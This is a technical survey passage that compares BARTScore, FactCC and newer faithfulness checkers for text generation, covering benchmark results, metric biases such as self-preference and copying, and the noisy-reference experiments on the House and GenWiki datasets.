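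The three datasets, BAGEL, SFRES and SFHOT, contain short descriptions of restaurants and hotels for spoken dialogue systems. The best version of BARTScore had an average Spearman correlation of 0.270 with human judgments, compared with 0.156 for ROUGE-1 and 0.219 for the earlier metric PRISM. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still weak. The human judges also rated informativeness, meaning how well the output captures the key content, so an output could get a high rating and still add something false.

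Fine-tuning BARTScore on paraphrases and adding phrases both raised its average on data-to-text but lowered its scores on all three faithfulness datasets. Few of the added phrases improved judgments of factual correctness. A version of BARTScore that works well for coverage may therefore be a poor choice for finding hallucinations.

### Text from related models

BARTScore tends to favour systems built on the same model as the metric. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, fine-tuned two sizes of BART and two of T5, another text-to-text model, on CNN/DailyMail. They then used each model both to write summaries and to score them in the source → output direction:

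| Summaries written by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model gives its own summaries the highest score. Nobody rated the summaries, so it is unclear which were best, but the models can't all have produced the best ones. The preference is weaker for summaries from a model of the same family but a different size, and T5-small scores BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's.

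This bias arises because summarisers search for a text to which their own model assigns high probability, so a metric based on the same model partly measures how successful the search was. Deutsch and colleagues make this argument about reference-free metrics in general. Any metric that scores an output from the source alone is in effect a generation model, and the output that model would generate will always get the top score.

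Their evidence comes from metrics other than BARTScore. On German-to-English translation, all but one of the machine systems scored higher on Prism-src than the human translators. However, they cite an earlier study that found no evidence that this bias harmed Prism-src's rankings. They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose systems rather than to measure progress, though they accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for measuring faithfulness.

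*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found the same bias in a larger test with 20 scoring models and 500 articles from each of two datasets. The bias was stronger when the models scored summaries against the source than when they used references. Switching to the source → output direction to avoid noisy references can therefore make this bias worse.

A model may give its own text a high score because the text is better, rather than because the model is biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this point about language models that act as judges. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for mistakes that judges make on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answer, and only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. The table from He and colleagues is less open to this objection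 because its rankings contradict each other.

The simplest precaution is to keep one model for evaluation and leave it out of the systems being compared. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests this but warns that some bias may remain because models share training data.

Prompting a large language model for a rating doesn't avoid the problem with likelihood either. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that such judges prefer text that is more predictable to a language model. In an example from *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a biased judge gives a correct but unlikely description of some data 3 out of 5 for coverage and gives a likelier description 5.

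### Length, copying and repetition

Dividing by length keeps long texts from losing points for every extra token, but it also rewards copying the source. When He et al. submitted whole articles as summaries of themselves, the copies scored −0.368 and the human-written summaries −1.376. Without the division, the copies scored lower (−166.25, against −82.95 for the human-written summaries), but the metric would then favour very short summaries. The copies' high score is wrong as a measure of summary quality but not of faithfulness, since a copied article is perfectly faithful to its source.

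BARTScore's handling of repetition is a clearer fault. He et al. added copies of a summary's last four tokens to its end. Ten copies lowered the average score to −1.486, but thirty raised it to −1.091, above the score of the original. Each repeat is easier to predict than the one before, so enough of them raise the average. Cutting off the end of a summary also didn't reliably lower the score.

But BARTScore's source → output direction is not listed as failing the tests with negated sentences or swapped names, which are closer to real hallucinations. It also did not fail the test with random strings of common phrases. These tests used averages over a whole dataset, so they show that such errors lower the score on average, not that the metric catches each one.

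Liu and colleagues found that most BART-based scoring models gave longer summaries higher scores, especially when scoring from the source. A system could therefore improve its score by writing more, even if the extra sentences were no more faithful than the rest. The released code also cuts both texts off at 1,024 tokens, twice FactCC's limit, so facts beyond that point in a long document can't count as support for the output.

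Yuan and colleagues found another weakness when they compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarisers with human rankings. The metric was worse at ranking extractive systems, which copy whole sentences, than abstractive ones, which write new text. They expected this to matter less as abstractive systems became more common. The human ratings measured coverage of the reference, so this result is weak evidence of how well BARTScore detects hallucinations.

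### How noisy references return through the model

BARTScore results depend heavily on which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, a researcher uses. The table shows Liu and colleagues' Spearman correlations with expert ratings of consistency on CNN/DailyMail summaries, all in the source → output direction:

| Scoring model | No fine-tuning | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.107 | 0.228 | −0.103 |
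| BART-large | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.060 |
| T5-small | 0.547 | 0.462 | 0.142 |

Liu and colleagues caution that their sample was too small for firm conclusions, but fine-tuning on XSum gives the worst result in every row. They attribute this to a preference for short summaries, since XSum's references are one sentence long.

Noisy references probably contribute too, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this. A model trained on XSum learns to produce details that aren't in the article, such as the end date of a rugby player's contract, and it will give those details a high probability when it scores summaries. The metric doesn't use a reference when it scores a summary, but its scores still depend on the thousands of references it was trained on. The default checkpoint in the released code is safer in this respect because it was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, whose references are much more faithful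 than XSum's.

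## How FactCC and BARTScore fare in independent tests on documents

*TRUE* is the broadest independent test of both metrics. In it, BARTScore separates faithful from unfaithful texts slightly better than FactCC. ROUGE-L computed against the source falls between the two, and newer entailment and question-answering methods do much better than all three.

*TRUE* combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether one text is faithful to another, and converts each judgment to a yes or no. The table shows ROC AUC multiplied by 100, so random scoring would get about 50. Every metric, including ROUGE-L, compares the text with its source instead of a reference. Q² is a question-answering metric of the kind that Maynez and colleagues tested. The entailment model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult entailment examples.

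| Dataset | Texts | ROUGE-L | FactCC | BARTScore | Q² | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries | 80.1 | 76.4 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 68.8 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| QAGS-CNN | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 67.1 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| MNBM | XSum summaries | 47.5 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 68.7 | 77.9 |
| QAGS-XSUM | XSum summaries | 52.9 | 64.9 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
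| BEGIN | dialogue | 86.4 | 64.4 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 82.6 |
| Q² dataset | dialogue | 66.8 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 71.2 | 55.3 | 65.6 | 86.1 | 77.7 |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 82.2 | 64.0 | 77.5 | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| FEVER | claims to check | 49.9 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| VitaminC | claims to check | 59.9 | 56.3 | 63.2 | 81.4 | 88.3 |
| Average without the last two | | 69.2 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 81.5 |

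The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because another metric in the study, SummaC, was trained on examples from them. SummaC uses an entailment model to check each summary sentence against each source sentence, and it averages 81.4.

BARTScore's lead over FactCC comes almost entirely from dialogue and paraphrases. On the five summarisation datasets, the two are practically tied (71.0 to 70.6). FactCC was trained only on news articles, so its poor results on dialogue are not surprising. But BARTScore's results vary more across the nine datasets in the average, with a standard deviation of about 11 points compared with about 8 for FactCC, based on the variances Wu and colleagues report. On QAGS-XSUM, BARTScore is barely better than chance.

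The study may slightly underrate BARTScore on summaries. It used the version fine-tuned on paraphrases, which did worse on faithfulness in BARTScore's original tests than the version fine-tuned only on CNN/DailyMail.

FactCC trails the best metrics partly because it is smaller. The entailment model has 100 times as many parameters. But training data seems to matter at least as much as size. A much smaller version of the entailment model still averages 76.8, and the classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on real system output reaches 84.8 with only 435 million parameters.

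### FRANK and the errors that FactCC catches

Mixing datasets can make a metric look better than it is. In FRANK, a set of 2,250 labelled summaries, Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. At these rates, a rule that called every CNN/DailyMail summary faithful and every XSum summary unfaithful would accept 90% of the faithful summaries and catch 63% of the unfaithful ones. Its ROC AUC would be about 76.5 (for a yes-or-no metric, ROC AUC equals balanced accuracy). FactCC scores almost the same on FRANK, at 76.4. BARTScore scores 86.1, but some of that could also come from telling the two datasets apart, because the new wording in XSum summaries tends to be less likely under the model.

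Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlations to remove the effects of the dataset and the summariser. FactCC's partial Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum. For ROUGE-1, computed against the reference, it was 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum. FactCC still ranked XSum summaries better than ROUGE-1 did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.25 compared with 0.09.

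To find out which errors each metric detects, the study left out one broad category of error at a time and measured how much each metric's correlation changed. A large drop means the metric was good at detecting the omitted category.

- Errors within a statement, such as a wrong verb, person or date: FactCC was the best metric tested. ROUGE-L's correlation with these errors was negative.
- Errors between sentences, such as an unclear pronoun or a wrong order of events: FactCC detected almost none, even though its training data includes swapped pronouns. DAE, Goyal and Durrett's metric based on grammatical links, was the best.
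- Statements that a reader can't verify from the article: FactCC detected some of these. This was also the category that ROUGE-L and BERTScore detected best.

BARTScore did not exist yet, so FRANK has no such breakdown for it.

### Newer summarisers make errors that are harder to find

Many tests of faithfulness metrics use summaries from old systems, whose mistakes are often obvious. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. The "old" group includes the pointer-generator, and the "recent" group consists of BART, Pegasus and T5. All 503 of FactCC's original test examples fall into the old group.

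The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail summaries. Each metric has a separate threshold for each dataset and age group in the first three columns of results, and a single threshold in the last column.

| Metric | Old | Early Transformers | Recent | Recent, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
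| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

These metrics score about ten points lower on average on summaries from recent systems than on those from older ones. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, drops from first place to fourth. Results on XSum are mixed, with some metrics doing better on recent summaries.

Tang and colleagues didn't test FactCC or BARTScore, but Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC also did significantly better on CNN/DailyMail summaries from systems without pretraining. They suggest that the artificial errors used to train FactCC most closely resemble those systems' mistakes.

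AggreFact also reports how often metrics catch unsupported details, which systems learn to add when trained on noisy references. When a summary's only error was a noun phrase that the article didn't support, SummaC-ZS caught it 81.8% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 48.6% on XSum. QuestEval caught it 72.3% and 40.6% of the time, respectively. Both metrics therefore missed a larger share of these errors on XSum, where such errors are most common.

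### How the threshold changes the result

FactCC's output is a probability, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. BARTScore's log-probabilities have no lower limit and no natural threshold, and typical scores vary from dataset to dataset. Here is an invented example with one faithful and one unfaithful summary from each of two datasets:

| Summaries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the article's wording | −0.5 | −1.5 |
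| Mostly new wording | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Within each dataset, the metric ranks the faithful summary above the unfaithful one, so its ROC AUC is 1. But no single threshold separates them in both datasets. A threshold of −1 rejects the faithful summary in new wording, and a threshold of −2.5 accepts the unfaithful one that stays close to the article. Combining all four summaries in one test set lowers the ROC AUC to 0.75.

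Real metrics have the same problem. Tang and colleagues found that every metric they analysed needed a higher threshold on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. The choice between separate thresholds and a single one can also change rankings considerably. In their last two columns, SummaC-Conv is the best of the five metrics on recent summaries with separate thresholds and the worst with one. Separate thresholds should help, but some were set using as few as 34 summaries, so they may have fitted chance patterns.

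On three datasets in *TRUE*, whichever of FactCC and BARTScore has the higher ROC AUC has the lower accuracy once both have a tuned threshold. On SummEval, FactCC has the higher ROC AUC (75.9 to 73.5), but BARTScore has the higher accuracy (68.9% to 65.3%). On MNBM and the Q² dataset, BARTScore leads on ROC AUC and FactCC on accuracy. The accuracies are inflated because the researchers tuned and tested the thresholds on the same data.

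Plain accuracy is also misleading here, since accepting every SummEval summary would be right 81.6% of the time, more often than either metric.

BARTScore can compare systems on one dataset without a threshold, but a verdict on a single text requires one, ideally set using labelled examples of the same kind of text.

### The copying problem

A summary that copies its article is usually faithful, so a metric can look accurate just by detecting copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested FactCC and DAE for this using *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density is a crude measure because a faithful summary and an unfaithful one get the same score if they copy equally long passages.

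On summaries from 16 CNN/DailyMail systems, density agreed with human judgments of faithfulness about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. FactCC correlated more strongly with density (0.59) than with the human judgments (0.36), and so did DAE (0.76 compared with 0.38).

The researchers then used each metric to pick the more faithful of two systems. They did this for all pairs, and again for only the pairs of systems that copy relatively little and that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

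| Metric | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

When comparing two faithful systems that copy little, FactCC picks the wrong one as more faithful over half the time. These systems had similar human ratings, so their true order is uncertain, but random errors in the ratings would push FactCC's accuracy towards 50%, not below it. The failure is serious because most modern summarisers belong to this group.

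The new metric was trained on FactCC's synthetic data alongside a second component that predicted density from the model's internal representation. Training penalised the model whenever this prediction was correct. A version without the second component got only 27.7% of the difficult pairs right, so the improvement came from removing the information about copying, not from the newer base model.

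Durmus and colleagues didn't test BARTScore, but the results in *TRUE* suggest that it depends on copying too. Across the 11 datasets, BARTScore's ROC AUC correlates with ROUGE-L's at 0.83, compared with 0.33 for FactCC's and −0.03 for the entailment model's. Eleven datasets are not many, but BARTScore's highest and lowest results fit this explanation. Its ROC AUC is 86.3 on BEGIN, where faithful replies have a ROUGE-L of 0.465 with their source and unfaithful ones 0.159. It falls to 53.8 on QAGS-XSUM, where ROUGE-L is almost the same for faithful and unfaithful summaries (0.051 and 0.050).

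Overlap with the source is some evidence of faithfulness, since most systems become more faithful when they copy more. But optimising for a metric that rewards this overlap tends to produce a system that copies. Switching from ROUGE to FactCC or BARTScore because the references contain hallucinations can therefore replace a bias towards those hallucinations with a bias towards the source's wording.

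Some researchers still treat new wording alone as a warning sign. Katwe and colleagues put 22 of 50 Pegasus summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles in their high-risk category because the summaries contained far more new word pairs than the references. This could be a reasonable way to pick summaries for human review, but it can't separate paraphrases from hallucinations.

### Harmless edits and empty phrases

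A faithfulness score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay about the same when someone only rephrases a sentence. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six newer metrics on summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts. For some metrics, including AlignScore, GPT-4's edits could change the score more than a correction did. GPT-4 may have introduced a few errors, though the researchers think this was rare.

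MiniCheck, one of the best-known trained checkers, had trouble with negation. Its score often fell after rewordings such as changing "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought".

Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error. AlignScore illustrates why. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against its best-matching chunk and averages the scores. If a summary's only sentence is false and scores 0.2, adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.6 without correcting the error. Averaging FactCC's probabilities over sentences has the same weakness, as does BARTScore's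 average over tokens.

Adding meaningless text, such as "the document discusses" or a sentence claiming that the summary was faithful, raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. In one handpicked example, such an addition raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap, and called an example hard if this classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics did worse on the hard examples. Some of that drop may come from bad labels. *TRUE* reports that 35 of 80 checked examples that all three of the best metrics had misclassified seemed mislabeled, compared with 10 of 100 random examples.

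### Trained checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers do the same job as FactCC, but with larger models and better training data. FactCC's training data was over a million examples generated by a program. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples of entailment, question answering, fact-checking and other tasks, according to *FaithLens* (2025). MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on only 35,000 examples, 14,000 from ANLI and 21,000 written by a large language model.

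The main current benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. They include summaries of news and meetings, answers to questions, and AggreFact's recent summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, with MiniCheck's scores from *HalluGuard* (2025) and the others from Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, who checked the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026:

| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-XSum |
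|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

Clef, d1-ultra and nimble-v4-max are "decision models", which output a probability for a closed question instead of writing text. GauntletScore runs questions about each part of a claim through up to three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The 95% confidence interval for its average is about two points wide, so the order of the leading systems means little.

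These comparisons do not include FactCC or BARTScore. Hobbs and Hinson mention FactCC only as an early checker. Both would probably score well below the metrics tested, since they were far behind the entailment models of 2022.

Most checkers now do worse on CNN/DailyMail summaries than on XSum summaries, unlike FactCC and BARTScore, which do better on them. Progress on CNN/DailyMail summaries has also been slow. In 2022, QuestEval scored 70.2 on what seems to be nearly the same set of recent CNN/DailyMail summaries, higher than any single model in the table, though its threshold was tuned on similar summaries.

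Wrong labels may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,749 examples sampled from 14 benchmarks and found 117 with the wrong label and 159 that were ambiguous. In their AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 after they corrected labels and removed ambiguous examples. Some examples were ambiguous because the claim gave a person's full name when the document didn't, as XSum's references tend to do.

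Cleaning up the labels also changed the rankings, moving MiniCheck-7B from second to fifth among nine models. It was particularly weak on claims that require combining several facts, and training on synthetic examples of such claims helped.

Specialised documents are another weakness. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B had a precision of 86.4% but a recall of only 45.6% on FinDVer, a set of claims about financial documents. Further training on synthetic financial claims raised its recall to 58.4%.

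Results from different papers can be hard to compare, even for the same checker. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 72.9 for MiniCheck, while *HalluGuard* reports a balanced accuracy of 59.2 for MiniCheck-7B. Besides using different metrics, the papers may also have used different examples.

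### Language models as judges

Asking a general language model whether a source supports a text worked poorly at first. With a single threshold, the four ChatGPT prompts that Tang and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies of only 52.5 to 56.3 on recent CNN/DailyMail summaries. By 2025, language models used this way were among the best methods. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score of all 13 models when the prompt included nine worked examples.

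In the tests by Ramprasad and Wallace, a GPT-4o-mini judge was also the most robust of the six metrics, and empty phrases hardly affected its scores. But it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, so that the true claim became unsupported. The judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. This mistake is rare, but when it happens, the judge is measuring factuality instead of faithfulness. For example, it might accept "Jean-Claude" as Juncker's first name even if the article never mentions it.

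Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. The general-purpose model that Hobbs and Hinson tested scored 79.6 on a sample of the benchmark, almost the same as GauntletScore's 80.0. It caught 2.0 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than GauntletScore did but accepted 2.7 points fewer of the supported ones. The two decision models inside GauntletScore are more lenient, each accepting about 89% of supported claims and catching about 67% of unsupported ones.

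At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker flags 67 of them but also flags 99 supported claims, so about 60% of its warnings are false alarms. The measured hallucination rate would be 16.6%, when the true rate is 10%.

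## House and GenWiki: both metrics applied to a linearised knowledge graph

Hashem and colleagues built a system that learns from noisy references to describe knowledge graphs, and they scored it with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L, BARTScore and FactCC. On house advertisements, it scored lower than JointGT, the system they started from, on the three reference-based metrics, but it scored highest of all the systems on BARTScore and FactCC. On Wikipedia text, the system with the best BARTScore was not the one with the best FactCC score.

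### Two noisy datasets

The House dataset comes from 53,220 records of house sales in Melbourne between 2013 and 2015. Each graph lists a house's features along with facts about the nearest school and station, and the reference is the estate agent's advertisement. The advertisement for the Clayton townhouse mentions a jarrah staircase, a 900mm cooktop and the spa bath, none of which is in the graph. About 33,000 houses are for training and 10,219 for testing.

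GenWiki pairs text from Wikipedia with graphs of facts from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed it for training without matched pairs, which are expensive to collect. A text and its graph therefore share some content but needn't match. In an example from Hashem and colleagues' conference talk, the graph of a 2001 youth football championship gives the host country and two venues, Rosario and Salta. The reference text adds the dates, four more cities and that it was the 13th championship. The version of GenWiki in this experiment has 750,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs.

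### Teaching a model to distrust its references

The new system adds two techniques to JointGT, a pretrained model that learns from graphs and texts together. One is *contrastive learning*, which trains the model to represent a text as similar to some texts and different from others. The researchers made similar texts for each reference by translating it into German and back. They used four references from other graphs as the different texts. On House, these had to come from houses that differed in all six major features, such as location, property type and number of bedrooms.

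For a reference with representation h, a similar text h⁺ and the different texts h⁻, the loss is

Loss = −log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)) / Σ e^(cos(h, h⁻)) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the similar text has a similarity of 0.9 and the four different texts have 0.6 each, the loss is 1.09. If training lowers each 0.6 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.69.

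This formula does not mark the spa bath as wrong. The back-translated advertisement also has a spa bath, so the model learns to treat the two texts as alike. The loss can still teach the model to distinguish this house's advertisement from another's, which should discourage text that would fit any house. Hashem and colleagues accept that hallucinations remain after this step and add a *control token* to reduce them further.

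A control token is an extra piece of input that tells the model what kind of text to write. Filippova had used the idea for tables. Here it works as follows:

1. Write each graph out as short sentences, such as "This house property type Apartment."
2. Compute the BARTScore between this text and the reference.
3. Sort the training pairs by score into three groups of about equal size, and label them low, medium and high hallucination.
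4. Train the model with the label added to each graph.
5. When generating text for a new graph, always set the label to "low".

Suppose that 5% of the references in the low group mention a spa bath that isn't in the graph, 15% in the medium group and 40% in the high group. Ordinary training would push the model towards mentioning one 20% of the time. With the label set to "low", it should do so only 5% of the time.

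However, the labels are relative, so a third of the references end up in the low group even if every advertisement in the dataset contains hallucinations. The labels also depend on BARTScore working on a linearised graph, and Yuan and colleagues had used its source → output direction only for document summaries.

### The results on House

The table shows the scores for the references, three existing systems and three versions of the new one. Like JointGT, GAP and GMP are pretrained models adapted to graphs. All scores except BARTScore are on a scale of 0 to 100.

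| Text | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References (sample of 5,000) | – | – | – | −4.564 | 48.48 |
| JointGT | 3.61 | 11.96 | 18.62 | −3.685 | 49.53 |
| GAP | 3.47 | 12.05 | 18.16 | −3.666 | 52.71 |
| GMP | 3.09 | 10.73 | 16.23 | −3.941 | 48.47 |
| Control token alone | 2.88 | 11.20 | 17.35 | −3.567 | 52.97 |
| Contrastive learning alone | 2.56 | 11.04 | 16.89 | −3.247 | 63.04 |
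| Full model | 2.54 | 11.06 | 16.86 | −3.245 | 63.61 |

BARTScore and FactCC rank the six systems in the same order. BLEU nearly reverses it, with a Spearman correlation of −0.83 with either metric. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since three of the six systems are versions of one model. But GMP is last on METEOR and ROUGE-L as well as on BARTScore and FactCC, so a low score against the references doesn't by itself indicate faithfulness.

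Hashem and colleagues expected the existing systems to do better on the reference-based metrics, because those systems imitate the advertisements more closely and the advertisements contain hallucinations. Their sample outputs for a house in the suburb of Niddrie support this. JointGT's text shares the stock phrase "opportunity to renovate and extend" with the real advertisement, while the new system's text omits it and so misses those matches. JointGT also gives the land size as about 690 square metres and GAP gives 697, while the advertisement has 665, so at least one of the two systems' figures is made up. The new system doesn't give a size.

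This is the predictable noise described in the WikiBio section, and reproducing it raises the score even more easily on House. With a ROUGE-L of 18.62, an added phrase raises the score if about one word in eleven matches the reference, and almost any estate agent's phrase will meet that threshold.

BLEU scores of 2.5 to 3.6 are also too low to be very informative about the content of the texts. Few four-word sequences match, and those that do are often phrases like "other features include". Length probably lowers the scores further, since the systems could write at most 128 tokens and two of the four Niddrie outputs break off mid-phrase.

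The new system still hallucinates. Its text for a house in Brunswick West offers a "double garage", although the graph lists one garage space.

### What the low scores of the references mean

The advertisements have the lowest BARTScore in the table, and their FactCC score is nearly tied for last. Hashem and colleagues conclude that the advertisements contain a lot of hallucination. The examples in the paper certainly do, but the scores are a poor measure of how much hallucination there is.

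BARTScore averages log-probability over every token, including those that make no claim about the house. In a hypothetical advertisement of 100 tokens, 40 state facts from the graph, with an average log-probability of −2. Another 30 are slogans such as "Luxury living in top location!", at −5, and the remaining 30 describe features that aren't in the graph, at −6. The advertisement scores −4.1. Without the slogans it would score −3.7, with the same false or unsupported features.

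The systems also have an advantage over the estate agents, because all those tested on House build on BART, and BART-based metrics tend to score text from related models higher. This bias should matter little when comparing the systems with each other, but it could widen the gap between their scores and the agents'.

GMP's outputs score 0.62 higher than the advertisements on BARTScore, but the FactCC scores differ by 0.01. The two metrics rank the systems in the same order but differ on whether GMP is more faithful than the advertisements it was trained on.

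FactCC's absolute scores are also hard to interpret because Hashem and colleagues don't explain how they turned its output into one number. The score of 48.48 can't be the average probability of the more likely label, which is never below 50. If it is the share of advertisements that FactCC classified as consistent, it is far too high, because hardly any real advertisement contains only what is in its graph. FactCC had no extrinsic hallucinations in its training data, so it may well miss most of them here. If the researchers scored each sentence separately, 48.48 is more plausible.

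### GenWiki and the GMP row

The results on GenWiki are less tidy:

| Text | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References (sample of 5,000) | – | – | – | −3.464 | 53.80 |
| CycleGT | 41.59 | 35.72 | 63.31 | −3.276 | 76.86 |
| JointGT | 37.93 | 32.60 | 59.06 | −2.299 | 79.94 |
| GMP | 35.43 | 32.68 | 57.63 | −1.601 | 76.62 |
| Control token alone | 37.01 | 32.38 | 59.57 | −2.268 | 81.98 |
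| Contrastive learning alone | 35.19 | 31.33 | 57.89 | −2.309 | 81.48 |
| Full model | 37.48 | 32.70 | 60.40 | −2.182 | 82.85 |

The test set has only 1,000 pairs, too few for the sample of references, so the first row is based partly on different texts from the other rows.

CycleGT, which learns without matched pairs, has the best score on all three reference-based metrics and the worst BARTScore of any system. The paper's sample outputs show how this can happen. The graph describes the musician Daniel Monte McLain, known as Country Dick Montana, who was born in Carmel and played in The Beat Farmers. The last column is a hand count of ROUGE-1 (F₁, ignoring punctuation and capitals):

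| System | What the output gets wrong or adds | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGT | moves Carmel to Montana, adds a place of death, makes him the founder of a band called Country Dick Montana | 0.78 |
| GMP | adds that he was a singer and songwriter | 0.56 |
| Full model | nothing, if his Californian home town is enough to call him American | 0.46 |
| JointGT | nothing, but states only when and where he was born | 0.40 |

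CycleGT's text is the worst but has by far the highest score, because it contains nearly all the right names, dates and places, and single-word matching doesn't measure how they are combined. The two texts without clear errors score lower because they are short.

GMP has the best BARTScore by a wide margin and the lowest FactCC score of the six systems. Its scores are the same in the published version of the paper, so they aren't an error in an early draft. GMP's BARTScore of −1.601 means a geometric mean probability of about 20% per token, compared with 11% for the full model. If FactCC scores are shares of the 1,000 test texts, the 6.2-point gap between GMP and the full model is also too large to be chance, but the 0.24-point gap between GMP and CycleGT could easily be chance.

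Across the six systems, the Spearman correlation between BARTScore and FactCC is only 0.09, but it rises to 0.90 when GMP is excluded. The two metrics therefore rank the other five systems similarly but rank GMP very differently.

Hashem and colleagues report that their model came second on BARTScore, but they don't discuss why GMP came first. GMP's description of McLain as an "American singer, songwriter, and musician" suggests one explanation. The phrase is very common on Wikipedia, so BART probably assigns each word a high probability given the one before, but the graph supports only "musician". A likelihood-based metric could therefore score the phrase highly even though a classifier might reject it.

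Formatting is another possible explanation. In the paper's example, GMP's output has normal commas, while the other systems leave a space before each one. A reader would ignore the difference, but BARTScore treats the two forms as different tokens. The dates in the graph also have the extra spaces, so it's unclear which systems would benefit.

Nobody rated these GenWiki outputs by hand, so it is unknown which metric scores GMP correctly. Neither score alone is therefore enough to call one of these systems the most faithful.

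The full model's lead is smaller on GenWiki than on House. It beats JointGT by 2.91 points on FactCC in the table and the conference slides, although the paper's text gives 1.55. With 1,000 texts per system, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, if the score is a share of texts and the two sets of outputs count as independent samples. The researchers suggest that the lead is larger on House because its references are noisier. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in text length, underlying model (BART on House, T5 on GenWiki) and choice of contrasting texts.

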